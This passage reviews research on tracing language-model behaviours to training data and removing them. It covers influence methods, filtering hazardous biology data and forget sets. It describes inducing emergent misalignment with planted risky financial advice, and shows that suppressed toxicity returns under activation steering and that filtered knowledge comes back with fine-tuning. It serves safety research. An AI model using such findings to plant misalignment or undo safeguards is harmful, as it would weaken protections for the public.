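The same test takes less compute when run on fine-tuning. The researchers mentioned earlier, who tried to filter out OLMo's broad habits, started with OLMo 3 7B before its supervised fine-tuning. They trained a small set of added weights on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the real fine-tuning data. They chose behaviours that seemed to appear at this stage, including bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, validating the user's feelings and refusing requests. They ranked all the examples for each behaviour in several ways, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained.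 A language model then graded the answers to 100 questions per behaviour.

These removals generally did no better than random ones. For the habit of presenting both sides, the researchers also ranked examples by a language-model judge's ratings and removed more and more of them in that order. The habit declined at the same rate as when they removed examples at random.

Refusal was the exception, which the researchers confirmed by adding examples instead of removing them. A model trained only on coding problems seldom refused, but adding the examples ranked highest for refusal to the training data brought the refusals back.

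To check whether their methods could work at all, the researchers built a case with a known bad source. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Fine-tuning on this mixture causes emergent misalignment, meaning the model gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to finance. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it selected and retrained the model.

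| Examples chosen by | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Activation probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |

Removing the documents the judge picked out eliminated the behaviour completely, because anyone who reads the risky advice can recognise it. EK-FAC did little better than random removal. The gap between them was 1.8 points, which is about one standard error, since each percentage comes from 800 answers. Oddly, EK-FAC left only slightly more bad examples in the data than the probe did (1,751 against 1,417), but the rate of misaligned answers was much higher (12.2% against 2.7%). Either EK-FAC missed the examples that mattered most, or the results vary a lot from one training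 run to the next.

The researchers' best guess about the main result is that fine-tuning did not teach most of these behaviours. OLMo 3 had already been mid-trained on 100 billion tokens, which included instructions and worked reasoning. Fine-tuning may simply switch the model into an assistant-like mode it already has, so almost any examples would work. Two further experiments support this. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone or reasoning problems alone also brought out the behaviours. And when the researchers cut off a fine-tuned model's answer just before a behaviour appeared and asked the mid-trained model to continue, it usually produced the behaviour too.

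This explanation does not cover every case. In the continuation test, fine-tuning had really taught two behaviours, refusal and the validation of feelings, and of these two, filtering worked only for refusal.

The findings on bold text are also in dispute. The researchers stripped every bold marker from the training examples, and the model still used bold as often as before. A reader who attempted a quick replication reported that stripping the right examples did reduce the use of bold. The same reader found that the model used bold in 69% of its answers before fine-tuning, while the researchers found 29%. The reader's check was informal and used different questions, but a higher starting rate would fit the idea that the model learned to use bold at an earlier stage of training.

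Another objection was that the work concerns fine-tuning and reveals little about filtering pretraining data. The researchers agreed, replying that they associate data filtering with post-training and regard pretraining as a separate topic. The objection matters for hazardous capabilities because a model probably gets most of its specialist knowledge from pretraining. Their model was also much weaker than the published OLMo 3. On a test of whether a model acts as an assistant, 49% of its answers scored above zero, compared with 98% for OLMo 3.

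### How MAGIC follows a document through training

EK-FAC works from the finished model, so it can miss what happened along the way. MAGIC avoids this by differentiating through the whole training run. Let $s_t$ be the state after $t$ steps, which includes the parameters and the running averages that the optimiser keeps. Each step computes a new state from the old one and from the gradients of the documents in that batch, $B_t$:

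$$s_{t+1} = h_t\Big(s_t,\; \sum_{i \in B_t} w_i \nabla L(z_i, s_t)\Big).$$

The weight $w_i$ is 1 in normal training, and setting it to 0 deletes the document. MAGIC computes how the final query loss would respond to a small change in each weight. It starts from the end of training and works backwards, carrying along the sensitivity of the final loss to the current state:

$$\Delta_T = \nabla L(q, s_T), \qquad \Delta_t = \Big(\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial s_t}\Big)^{\top} \Delta_{t+1}, \qquad I(z_i,q) = -\sum_{t:\, i \in B_t} \Big(\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial w_i}\Big)^{\top} \Delta_{t+1}.$$

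The minus sign makes the score positive for documents that help.

A model with one parameter trains on two documents, one per step, at a learning rate of 0.1. The first document has a gradient of 2 and the second a gradient of 1. The curvature during the second step is 5, and the query gradient after training is 3. The second document moves the parameter by −0.1 and changes the query loss by −0.3, so its influence is 0.3. The first document moves the parameter by −0.2, but the second step undoes half of this because 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the first document's influence is also 0.3. A plain dot product of gradients would score the first document twice as high as the second.

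In this example, the second step shrinks the effect of the first document. Steps can also magnify earlier effects, and then the sensitivity grows as MAGIC works backwards.

### Arithmetic learned from scratch

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tried MAGIC on a skill whose sources they controlled. They trained models with 86 and 152 million parameters on equal amounts of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four families:

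- worked examples, which state a problem and solve it step by step in the same format as the test;
- primitive facts, which are single operations such as 88 × 2 = 176;
- verbal procedures, which describe the steps in English;
- code traces, which present them as lines of a program.

The training data included problems that required multiplying and then adding, but none that required adding and then multiplying. The test consisted of 200 problems of the second kind. The larger model solved all 200 after a third of its training, and models trained without arithmetic solved none.

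MAGIC failed over a full training run. In the smaller model, the sensitivity grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each of the 30,518 steps backwards. Growth of 0.45% a step multiplies a number by more than 10<sup>59</sup> over that many steps, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent anything above about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were not finite. Lee and colleagues then capped the sensitivity at each step, which gave every document a finite score, but the LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs. With 12 retrained models per run, neither value is distinguishable from chance.

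The attribution method worked very well over short stretches of training. The researchers trained the 152-million-parameter model for 100 more steps on new data from each of four points before, during and after it acquired the skill, and applied the method only to those steps. They then repeated each stretch 48 times, leaving out a random 1% of the data each time. The median LDS was at least 0.99 in three of the stretches and 0.86 in the one where the skill first appeared. A dot product of gradients at the starting checkpoint scored at most 0.21 in the two stretches where they tried it. They could not complete a comparison with TrackStar, and they did not test EK-FAC.

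These scores predict small changes in loss. The number of solved problems hardly changed over a stretch of 100 steps, so the high LDS values do not show that MAGIC can predict when a model gains or loses the skill.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, help explain why the length of training matters. They compared the predictions of AdamW-influence, which also follows the optimiser's steps, with the actual effect of leaving one example out of one step. Such methods extrapolate linearly, so each later step adds a little error, and the errors accumulate until the end of training. A higher learning rate makes each error larger. When they fine-tuned a billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.67 at their lowest learning rate and 0.28 at a rate twelve times higher.

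Lee and colleagues also found that accuracy declined as training runs got longer. In one series of tests on the smaller model, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400. Capping the sensitivity may also have lowered the full-run scores, but accuracy had already collapsed in runs a small fraction as long. Pretraining a large model takes hundreds of thousands of steps.

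### Rankings that hold for only one run

A developer who traces a capability wants to change the next model, which will have different starting weights and probably different settings. Lee and colleagues therefore compared the influence rankings of the same blocks of text across runs. The rank correlation between two runs was never above 0.09 when they changed the batch size, the optimiser or its damping, and was between 0.00 and 0.08 when they changed the random seed. With correlations this low, a list of the most influential blocks from one run would be almost useless for another.

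Dai and colleagues did not face this problem because they retrained every model with the same starting weights and data order as the model used for attribution. It is unknown how much of the damage to grammar would remain with new starting weights.

Patterns by family did carry over. Worked examples and primitive facts were over-represented among the most helpful 5% of blocks in nearly every configuration. They were about equally over-represented among the most harmful 5%, so their average scores were close to zero and changed sign from one stretch to another. Averaging scores over groups of documents, as Matlin and colleagues did with OLMo 3, can therefore miss the families that matter most, as it would have on these data.

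Lee and colleagues deleted each family in full to find out which ones the model needed. They started from the point where the larger model could solve 17 of the 200 problems and trained it for eight passes over the remaining data. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Family deleted | Share of the most helpful blocks, relative to chance | Problems solved out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 0 |
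| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 143.7 |
| Random blocks | – | 148 |

The two columns rank the families in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Deleting any arithmetic family left a smaller share of arithmetic in the training data than random deletion did (43% instead of 50%), which could account for some of the smaller losses.

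The zero for worked examples is ambiguous because only worked examples use the format of the test, so the model may have lost the format but kept the ability to do arithmetic. In other tests, models of this kind solved up to 99% of problems in one notation and at most 2% of the same problems in English. Testing the model in a notation it still knew would have settled the question. An evaluator who deletes documents about a hazardous skill faces the same ambiguity if all the test questions share one format.

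### Deleting examples and reversing them

Simply removing the top-ranked examples did poorly at reducing toxic language, even in a small model trained from scratch. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text. They ranked the training examples by EK-FAC influence estimates, computed against the mean gradient of a set of toxic completions. Removing up to 10% of the examples and retraining reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the examples reduced it by 33% but made the model clearly less fluent.

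Replacing all the text flagged by a toxicity classifier with clean text worked better, reducing toxicity by 39%, as measured by the most toxic of 25 completions for each prompt. The same classifier graded the results, which favoured this method. Even so, most of the toxicity remained, which suggests that the model could also learn it from text that looks mostly harmless.

Coalson and colleagues subtracted the mean gradient of harmless queries, computed influence scores for single tokens instead of whole examples, and selected about 2% of all tokens. They then trained the model to give these tokens a low probability instead of deleting them. Toxicity fell by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5 across four models. Scores from a small model worked about as well as scores from a larger one, so the selection carried over between models.

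However, the model trained this way had apparently learned to suppress toxic text that it could still produce. The researchers found a direction in its activations related to toxicity and pushed the activations the opposite way, and the model then produced toxic text for every prompt. For a hazardous capability, suppression would be a weaker safeguard than a model that had never learned the capability.

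*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) compared deletion and reversal on a flaw that OLMo 2 7B acquired during preference training, in which each example pairs a preferred reply with a rejected one. Before this training, the model almost never complied with harmful requests that ended in a harmless instruction such as a word limit. Afterwards, it complied with 7.6% of them.

One study traced a model's harmful replies to its training data using activations instead of gradients. For each of the 378,341 pairs of replies, the researchers subtracted the model's average activation on the rejected reply from that on the preferred one. They ranked the pairs by how closely this difference aligned with the activation difference between complying and refusing on 150 test prompts. Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and retraining cut the rate of harmful replies by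 63%, to 2.9%. Removing pairs at random left the rate at 6.7%.

A language-model judge reached 3.6% with the same number of removals, and the gradient method LESS reached 5.8%. With only 3,000 removals, both did better than the activation method. The ranking of the three methods is uncertain because the published margins of error do not include variation between training runs, and results from the three random removals ranged from 6.7% to 8.2%.

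Many of the top pairs were mistakes, in which the preferred reply complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. When Xiao and Aranguri swapped the two replies in the top 30,000 pairs, the harmful rate fell by 78%, but the model's score on a mathematics test also fell, from 72.5% to 68.2%.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether fine-tuned models decline to answer questions that have no answer, using four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to pick the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples predicted to help this behaviour most and the 2.5% predicted to harm it most. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. When they instead rewrote the replies in the same examples to encourage or discourage declining, the behaviour changed strongly in the intended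 direction, and usually by more than when they rewrote random examples.

The ranking had therefore identified examples that can affect the behaviour, even though deleting them changed it very little. Deleting an example removes only its own small effect, and the model can learn the same thing from the remaining data, whereas a rewritten example trains the model against the behaviour. When deletion has little effect, that is good evidence that the documents were not necessary, but only weak evidence that the ranking is wrong.

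### Why the results differ

Each pair of these experiments differs in more than one way, so any explanation is tentative. The table compares only the removals, not the penalties, swaps or rewrites.

| What was traced | Parameters | Training stage | Share removed | Present before that training? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 67 million | From scratch | 2.5% | No | Median of 12 points worse than random removal |
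| Arithmetic, by family | 152 million | Early in training | 12.5% | Barely | 0 to 144 problems solved, compared with 148 |
| Toxicity | 160 million | From scratch | Up to 10% | No | Toxicity at most 10% lower than with all data |
| Assistant behaviours | 7 billion | Fine-tuning | 10% or 25% | Mostly | No better than random removal, except for refusal |
| Declining to answer | 1 to 7 billion | Fine-tuning | 2.5% | Unclear | Weak and inconsistent |
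| Compliance after a harmless instruction | 7 billion | Preference training | 8% | Almost never | 2.9% harmful, compared with 6.7% |

The share of training data removed explains little about how much a capability weakens. Removing 2.5% of the sentences damaged the model's grammar, while removing 25% of the examples left most assistant behaviours no weaker than random removal did. In the retraining on FTRACE-TREX, removing less than 1% of the examples lowered the model's score on the chosen facts by 30 points or more.

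The effect of model size is harder to judge, because the larger models were also the fine-tuned ones. The clearest successes for EK-FAC come from models with at most 300 million parameters, and its failures include models with 1 to 7 billion. But removal also failed in the toxicity experiment, which used a small model trained from scratch. It worked at 7 billion parameters in the preference study, though with a different ranking method.

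An explanation based on whether the model already had the behaviour fits the results better, because removing fine-tuning data cannot take away what an earlier stage taught. Removal worked for OLMo 2's flaw, which preference training had introduced, and failed for most of the habits that OLMo 3 already had. The same reasoning favours filtering data before pretraining, since no earlier stage could have taught the behaviour.

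How widely the relevant examples are spread through the training data also seems to matter. A few thousand mislabelled pairs can cause a narrow flaw, whereas a language model can pick up toxic language from all over the web. This would explain why toxicity survived removal even though the model was trained from scratch. It might also explain why filtering could not stop the model from validating feelings, even though it learned to do so in fine-tuning.

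The studies also measured different things. Dai and colleagues ranked sentences by their effect on the model's choice between a right and a wrong sentence, then tested the same kind of choice on new pairs. When a model only slightly prefers the right sentence, a small change is enough to reverse its answer. The tests of toxicity and assistant behaviours graded freely written text, which is further from the quantity that influence scores predict. Hazardous capabilities also appear in freely written text, so the grammar results may overstate how much removing the top-ranked documents would weaken them.

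Nobody has published this test for a capability that a model with billions of parameters learned in pretraining, mainly because retraining takes so much compute. Dai and colleagues used about 5,700 GPU-hours to train a tiny model 275 times, and 190 GPU-hours to compute all the influence scores. Training OLMo 3 7B twice, once without the top-ranked documents and once as a control, would take about 350,000 GPU-hours at the speed assumed earlier.

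Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, propose a design that needs less retraining. They start from a checkpoint saved partway through pretraining, change the relevant documents in the next portion of the data, and retrain on that portion alone. They chose the documents by shared terms and text search, and concluded that such methods do not fully explain what a model knows. Researchers could use influence scores to choose the documents instead. But the checkpoint would already contain what the model had learned by then, so the test would suit skills that emerge during the chosen portion and could miss the sources of skills the model had begun to learn earlier.

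## Whether a ranking can be turned into a forget set

A developer who wants to remove a capability needs a definite list of documents, but attribution only gives each document a score. A list made from those scores has to meet five requirements to serve as a forget set.

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| The capability falls | Retrain without the listed documents, and compare with a model that lost as many random documents on the same subjects |
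| Other capabilities survive | Test the retrained model on general exams and on harmless neighbouring skills, such as ordinary biology |
| The list misses few of the responsible documents | Plant documents with known content before training and count how many the list includes |
| The list is stable | Build it again with another training run, other queries and another attribution method, and count the shared documents |
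| The capability does not return cheaply | Fine-tune the retrained model on the missing material and count the tokens it needs to recover |

The last requirement matters most for models with public weights, because anyone can fine-tune them. Documents missing from the forget set may make this requirement harder to meet. A model that has trained on a few thousand missed pages about a technique could fail an exam on it and still need very little fine-tuning to pass.

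### Where to cut the ranking

A ranking does not show where the responsible documents end. Influence scores fall gradually from the top, and zero is not a useful boundary because noise gives roughly half of all unrelated documents a positive score. In OLMo 3's corpus of 1.26 billion unique documents, that would be about 630 million. Adding up scores until they account for the whole capability is also unreliable, since the sum can badly misjudge the effect of removing many similar documents together. The reliable way to choose a cut-off is to retrain the model without the documents above each candidate cut-off, which takes one pretraining run per candidate.

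Even a very good ranking produces a list of mostly unrelated documents. Suppose 50,000 of the 1.26 billion documents support a hazardous skill, and the top 0.1% of the ranking contains 70% of them. If the developer removed that top 0.1%, they would remove 1.26 million documents, of which 35,000 (2.8%) support the skill, and leave the other 15,000 supporting documents in the corpus.

The table compares different cutoffs, assuming that the scores of supporting and unrelated documents both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that supporting documents score 3.6 standard deviations higher on average. This assumption is generous, because a random supporting document would outrank a random unrelated one 99.5% of the time.

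| Share removed | Documents removed | Supporting documents among them | Share that supports the skill | Supporting documents left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 12,600 | 9,000 | 71% | 41,000 |
| 0.01% | 126,000 | 22,000 | 18% | 28,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.26 million | 35,000 | 2.8% | 15,000 |
| 1% | 12.6 million | 45,000 | 0.4% | 5,000 |
| 10% | 126 million | 49,500 | 0.04% | 500 |

Experts could read all 12,600 documents in the shortest list, but that list misses more than four fifths of the supporting documents. Reading the list of 1.26 million would take 21,000 hours at one minute per document. The cuts would also disproportionately miss pages that repeat one another, because such pages tend to have low individual scores. A protocol that appears on forty sites could therefore survive most of the cuts.

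### What a broad cut would remove

A list may still be usable when 97% of its documents are wrongly included, if those documents are easy to replace. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed about 35 million documents, or 8.42% of a web corpus, because they contained certain biological terms. They applied the same filter to a smaller corpus used at the end of training. The resulting model's average score on four general benchmarks was only half a point lower than a model trained on the unfiltered data.

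Removing the unrelated documents near the top of an influence ranking would be a less random loss, because they would tend to be texts that resemble the queries or teach something needed to answer them, such as biology papers and technical manuals. Dolma 3 contains 16.57 million documents of academic writing on health. If all the unrelated documents came from there, cutting the top 0.1% of the ranking would remove 7% of this health writing, and cutting the top 1% would remove about three quarters of it. The model could then lose a good deal of ordinary medical knowledge.

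Some of the 50,000 supporting documents would be just as hard to give up, because they also support a lot of harmless work. These include general procedural texts, like those that Ruis and colleagues found to influence how models solve simple mathematics problems. But keeping them would preserve whatever part of the hazardous skill depends on them.

### Whether two rankings give the same list

The choice of attribution method can change the list almost completely. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. Four use gradients, three use the model's internal states, two use separate embedding models and three use shared words. The researchers fine-tuned seven models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets and compared the methods' scores on 1,000 random documents for each combination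 of model and dataset.

Rank correlations were low between methods of different kinds and negligible between gradient and embedding methods. Even among the gradient methods, the version with a curvature correction was almost uncorrelated with the plain versions.

Schoenegger and Roth also took random pairs of documents and used one method's scores to predict which of the two another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same kind. Among methods of different kinds, only the pairings of a shared-word method with an embedding method exceeded 65%. They conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents even when their full rankings differ.

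That conclusion is doubtful, because for random pairs the two measures carry nearly the same information. If two methods order a share $c$ of all pairs the same way, Kendall's rank correlation is

$$\tau = 2c - 1.$$

The prediction model can also learn to reverse an order, so 75% accuracy is consistent with a correlation of either 0.5 or −0.5. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero would suggest that two methods produce similar rankings on some queries and reversed rankings on others. In that case, neither method could replace the other for building a forget set.

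The comparison may understate agreement about the most influential documents. Most of 1,000 random documents have little influence on any given query, so the correlations partly reflect noise. But even a high overall correlation does not guarantee similar lists of top documents. If two sets of scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, only about 26% of the documents in the top 0.1% of one set are also in the top 0.1% of the other. With a correlation of 0.3, the overlap is about 1.5%.

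Rankings also change from one training run to the next, as Lee and colleagues found, so a list of individual documents may not suit the next model. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) similarly argues that the examples with the most influence in the past need not be the best ones to train on next. A developer could score several runs and keep only the documents that rank highly in all of them, but each run needs its own training and gradient pass. Lists of whole categories, such as virology methods papers, are more likely to carry over to the next model.

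### Writing queries for a hazardous capability

The most readily available query set for biological hazards is WMDP-Bio, part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Its 1,273 multiple-choice questions test knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself, including dual-use virology, viral vectors and the history of bioterrorism.

Many of the questions are poor queries because a model can answer them without the knowledge being tested. O'Brien and colleagues gave three language models only the answer options, and all three still picked the right answer for 405 questions (32%). Always choosing the longest option gives 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore also reported results on the other 868 questions, and on 1,076 questions for which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. An evaluator could use both sets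 as queries.

Even fewer questions are useful when the model is weak. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered data got 43% of the 868 questions right. Allowing for lucky guesses, only about 210 of those correct answers came from what it had learned, and attribution can explain only those.

WMDP-Bio also leaves out much of what makes a model dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues point out that it tests facts, whereas real misuse may require interpreting images or using tools over many steps. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which uses WMDP to test a different safeguard, notes that the benchmark's creators removed operationally sensitive information before releasing it. As a result, no query covers the most dangerous details, and a document whose main value is a troubleshooting tip could rank low.

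A developer could instead ask experts to write private questions with full answers. But in a long answer, the gradients of irrelevant words can outweigh those of the few words that matter. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* when they traced harmful replies to fine-tuning data, because most of the words in a harmful reply are harmless.

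To address this, the researchers used known bad training examples as queries. In one test they hid 97 unsafe examples among about 41,700 others. A safety classifier flagged fewer than 200 examples, people checked these by hand, and the researchers ranked the whole dataset by its gradient similarity to the confirmed unsafe ones. Across their jailbreaking tests, this improved a combined measure of precision and recall by up to 7.5% over the best existing detectors.

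For a hazardous capability, the equivalent would be a few dozen documents that experts have confirmed to be dangerous. The ranking would then favour similar documents, so it would be better at finding more protocols than at finding the general texts that help a model understand those protocols.

### Filtering by content

The main alternative to influence ranking is to filter the corpus by subject before training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens. They had a language model extract 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 papers in a collection on hazardous biology that WMDP's creators had assembled. Their strong filter removes every document that contains at least two of these terms. A milder version uses a small classifier to decide which of those documents to remove.

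They applied the filters separately to the main pretraining corpus and to the final 50 billion tokens, which contained more scientific text. Guessing scores 25% in every column of the table.

| Filter on the main corpus | Filter on the final tokens | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, answers rated separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Terms only | Terms only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
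| Terms only | Terms and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Terms and classifier | Terms and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

When the models rated each answer separately, filtering brought them down to about chance. On multiple-choice questions, they kept at least half of their advantage over chance, even though the researchers had already removed the questions that models could answer from the options alone. The models may have kept some real knowledge or found other shortcuts.

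The test also favours the filter. The filter's terms came from a collection that includes papers used to write WMDP's questions, so the filter started with unusually good information about what the test would cover. A developer facing an unfamiliar hazard would have less information.

The filter removed far more than it needed to. On labelled test documents, the list of terms caught 98% of those about hazardous biology, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were about that subject. Precision on web text was probably much lower. Filtering by the terms alone removed 8.42% of the main corpus. Adding a classifier set to a higher threshold as a second stage reduced this to 0.94%.

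Filtering made the knowledge hard to restore. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. That is still a modest amount of computation, since each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to have more trouble finding good data than paying for computation.

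The filtered models could also use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. They answered questions about a paper well when given its abstract. A forget set drawn from influence scores would have the same weakness, because neither method removes a model's ability to use information in its prompt.

### Filtering tokens, and suppressing what remains

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens as well as whole documents from the training data. Because their largest models had 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous skills, Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They trained a small classifier to flag medical tokens, replaced those tokens with a placeholder and excluded them from the training loss.

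The largest model trained with token filtering did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model would with one 7,000th of the training compute. For document filtering, the figure was one 30th. The token-filtered model also scored close to chance on two medical exams. It did slightly worse in biology, and the researchers detected no loss in other subjects.

A filter has no natural cut-off either, but its developer can compare many cut-offs in small models, since the same classifier works for every model. Rathi and Radford did this with a 521-million-parameter model, removing between 3% and 50% of the tokens. Stricter filtering reduced the model's medical capability further but also made it worse at everything else. This comparison would be less reliable for influence rankings, because a small model may lack the hazardous capability or learn it from different documents.

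The two studies differ on how well document filtering resists fine-tuning. To restore medical knowledge, Rathi and Radford needed only 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens after document filtering as after RMU, an unlearning method, but 13 times as many after token removal. They measured the loss on medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues measured exam answers and compared filtering with a different safeguard, so either the measure or the safeguard could explain the difference.

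Suppression can add to the effect of filtering. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) interleaved training on a filtered corpus with steps that raised the loss on the unwanted material. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. This use of a forget set would probably require a more precise list than simple removal does, because it would raise the loss on every harmless document in the set.

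### Influence scores against content filters

Content filters require much less computation. O'Brien and colleagues report that their most compute-intensive filter used 0.83% as many operations as training. By the earlier formula, computing a gradient for every token in the same corpus would take at least 86 times as many operations as that filter. Their filtering run still occupied 80 GPUs for a day and a half, which is 18% of the GPU-hours for one training run.

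People can also inspect a list of terms, argue about it and apply it to the next corpus. A reviewer can't tell from an influence score why a particular page should be removed. A filter works before anyone has trained a model with the hazardous skill, whereas attribution requires such a model.

The argument for influence scores is that they can identify documents that contribute to a capability but that no topic filter would flag. Dai and colleagues' grammar experiments showed that such indirect evidence can matter a great deal. Influence scores can also pick up relevant text in languages or formats that a filter's designers did not anticipate. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this gap in their own method, which flags text that contains medical knowledge, whereas an ideal filter would remove whatever improves the capability. They mention the possibility of filtering by influence but did not try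 it.

Some evidence from fine-tuning supports using influence scores to choose which examples to remove. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports that, in one setting, retraining without the 30 examples LESS ranked highest produced a safer model than retraining without the 30 a safety classifier chose. But finding a few dozen bad examples in a fine-tuning set is much easier than finding the sources of a skill in a billion documents.

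*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) raises the central question here, whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless-looking data that a filter has approved. The results in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that unsafe factual knowledge mostly doesn't emerge this way in a model with 7 billion parameters, since the model scored at about chance on one version of the test when trained without the flagged documents. A larger model might infer more from the remaining documents. Planning and troubleshooting may also depend more on general text than factual knowledge does.

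Influence scores have not yet fixed the known failures of filtering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* draws the same contrast and adds that filtering has not produced durable safeguards for niche scientific topics. Deleting the documents with the highest influence scores also had little effect on toxicity and most of OLMo's assistant habits. Niche science is more promising because the relevant documents are few and specific, but nobody has tested influence-based removal there.

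### Using both

A developer could filter by content first and use influence scores to look for what the filter missed. The developer would train a model on the filtered corpus, check how much of the capability remains, and score a sample of the documents the filter kept. If one kind of document had a high average score, the developer could read some examples and extend the filter to cover it. The final filter would consist of rules that people can inspect and would depend less on the noisy scores of individual documents.

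*Concept Influence* tested something similar in fine-tuning. The researchers grouped training examples by interpretable features of the model's activations, then removed the data associated with the most influential features. This reduced the unwanted trait, and more so when they ranked the features with Concept Influence than with ordinary influence functions.

Influence scores could also correct a filter that removes too much. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* flagged about 35 million documents in the main corpus. Computing gradients for those alone would take roughly a twelfth of the compute of a full pass, if they are average in length. The developer could then return the lowest-scoring documents to the corpus. A mistake would put hazardous text back, so an expert or a language-model judge would still need to check them for explicit protocols.

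No published study appears to have scored a full pretraining corpus for a hazardous capability. Chang and colleagues scored all of C4, but for ordinary facts, and Matlin and colleagues scored a sample for social and scientific reasoning.

The *Deep Ignorance* models would suit a direct comparison because the unfiltered model and its filtered counterparts already exist. Researchers could score the unfiltered model's corpus against WMDP-Bio, remove as many documents as the filter did, and train one more model. The gradient pass would take at least 15,700 GPU-hours at the speed assumed earlier, and O'Brien and colleagues report about 15,600 for a training run. The total is less than a tenth of the estimate for retraining OLMo 3 7B twice. The comparison would be fairer to both methods if researchers held back some questions from the query set and added new ones on topics that the filter's source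 papers do not cover.
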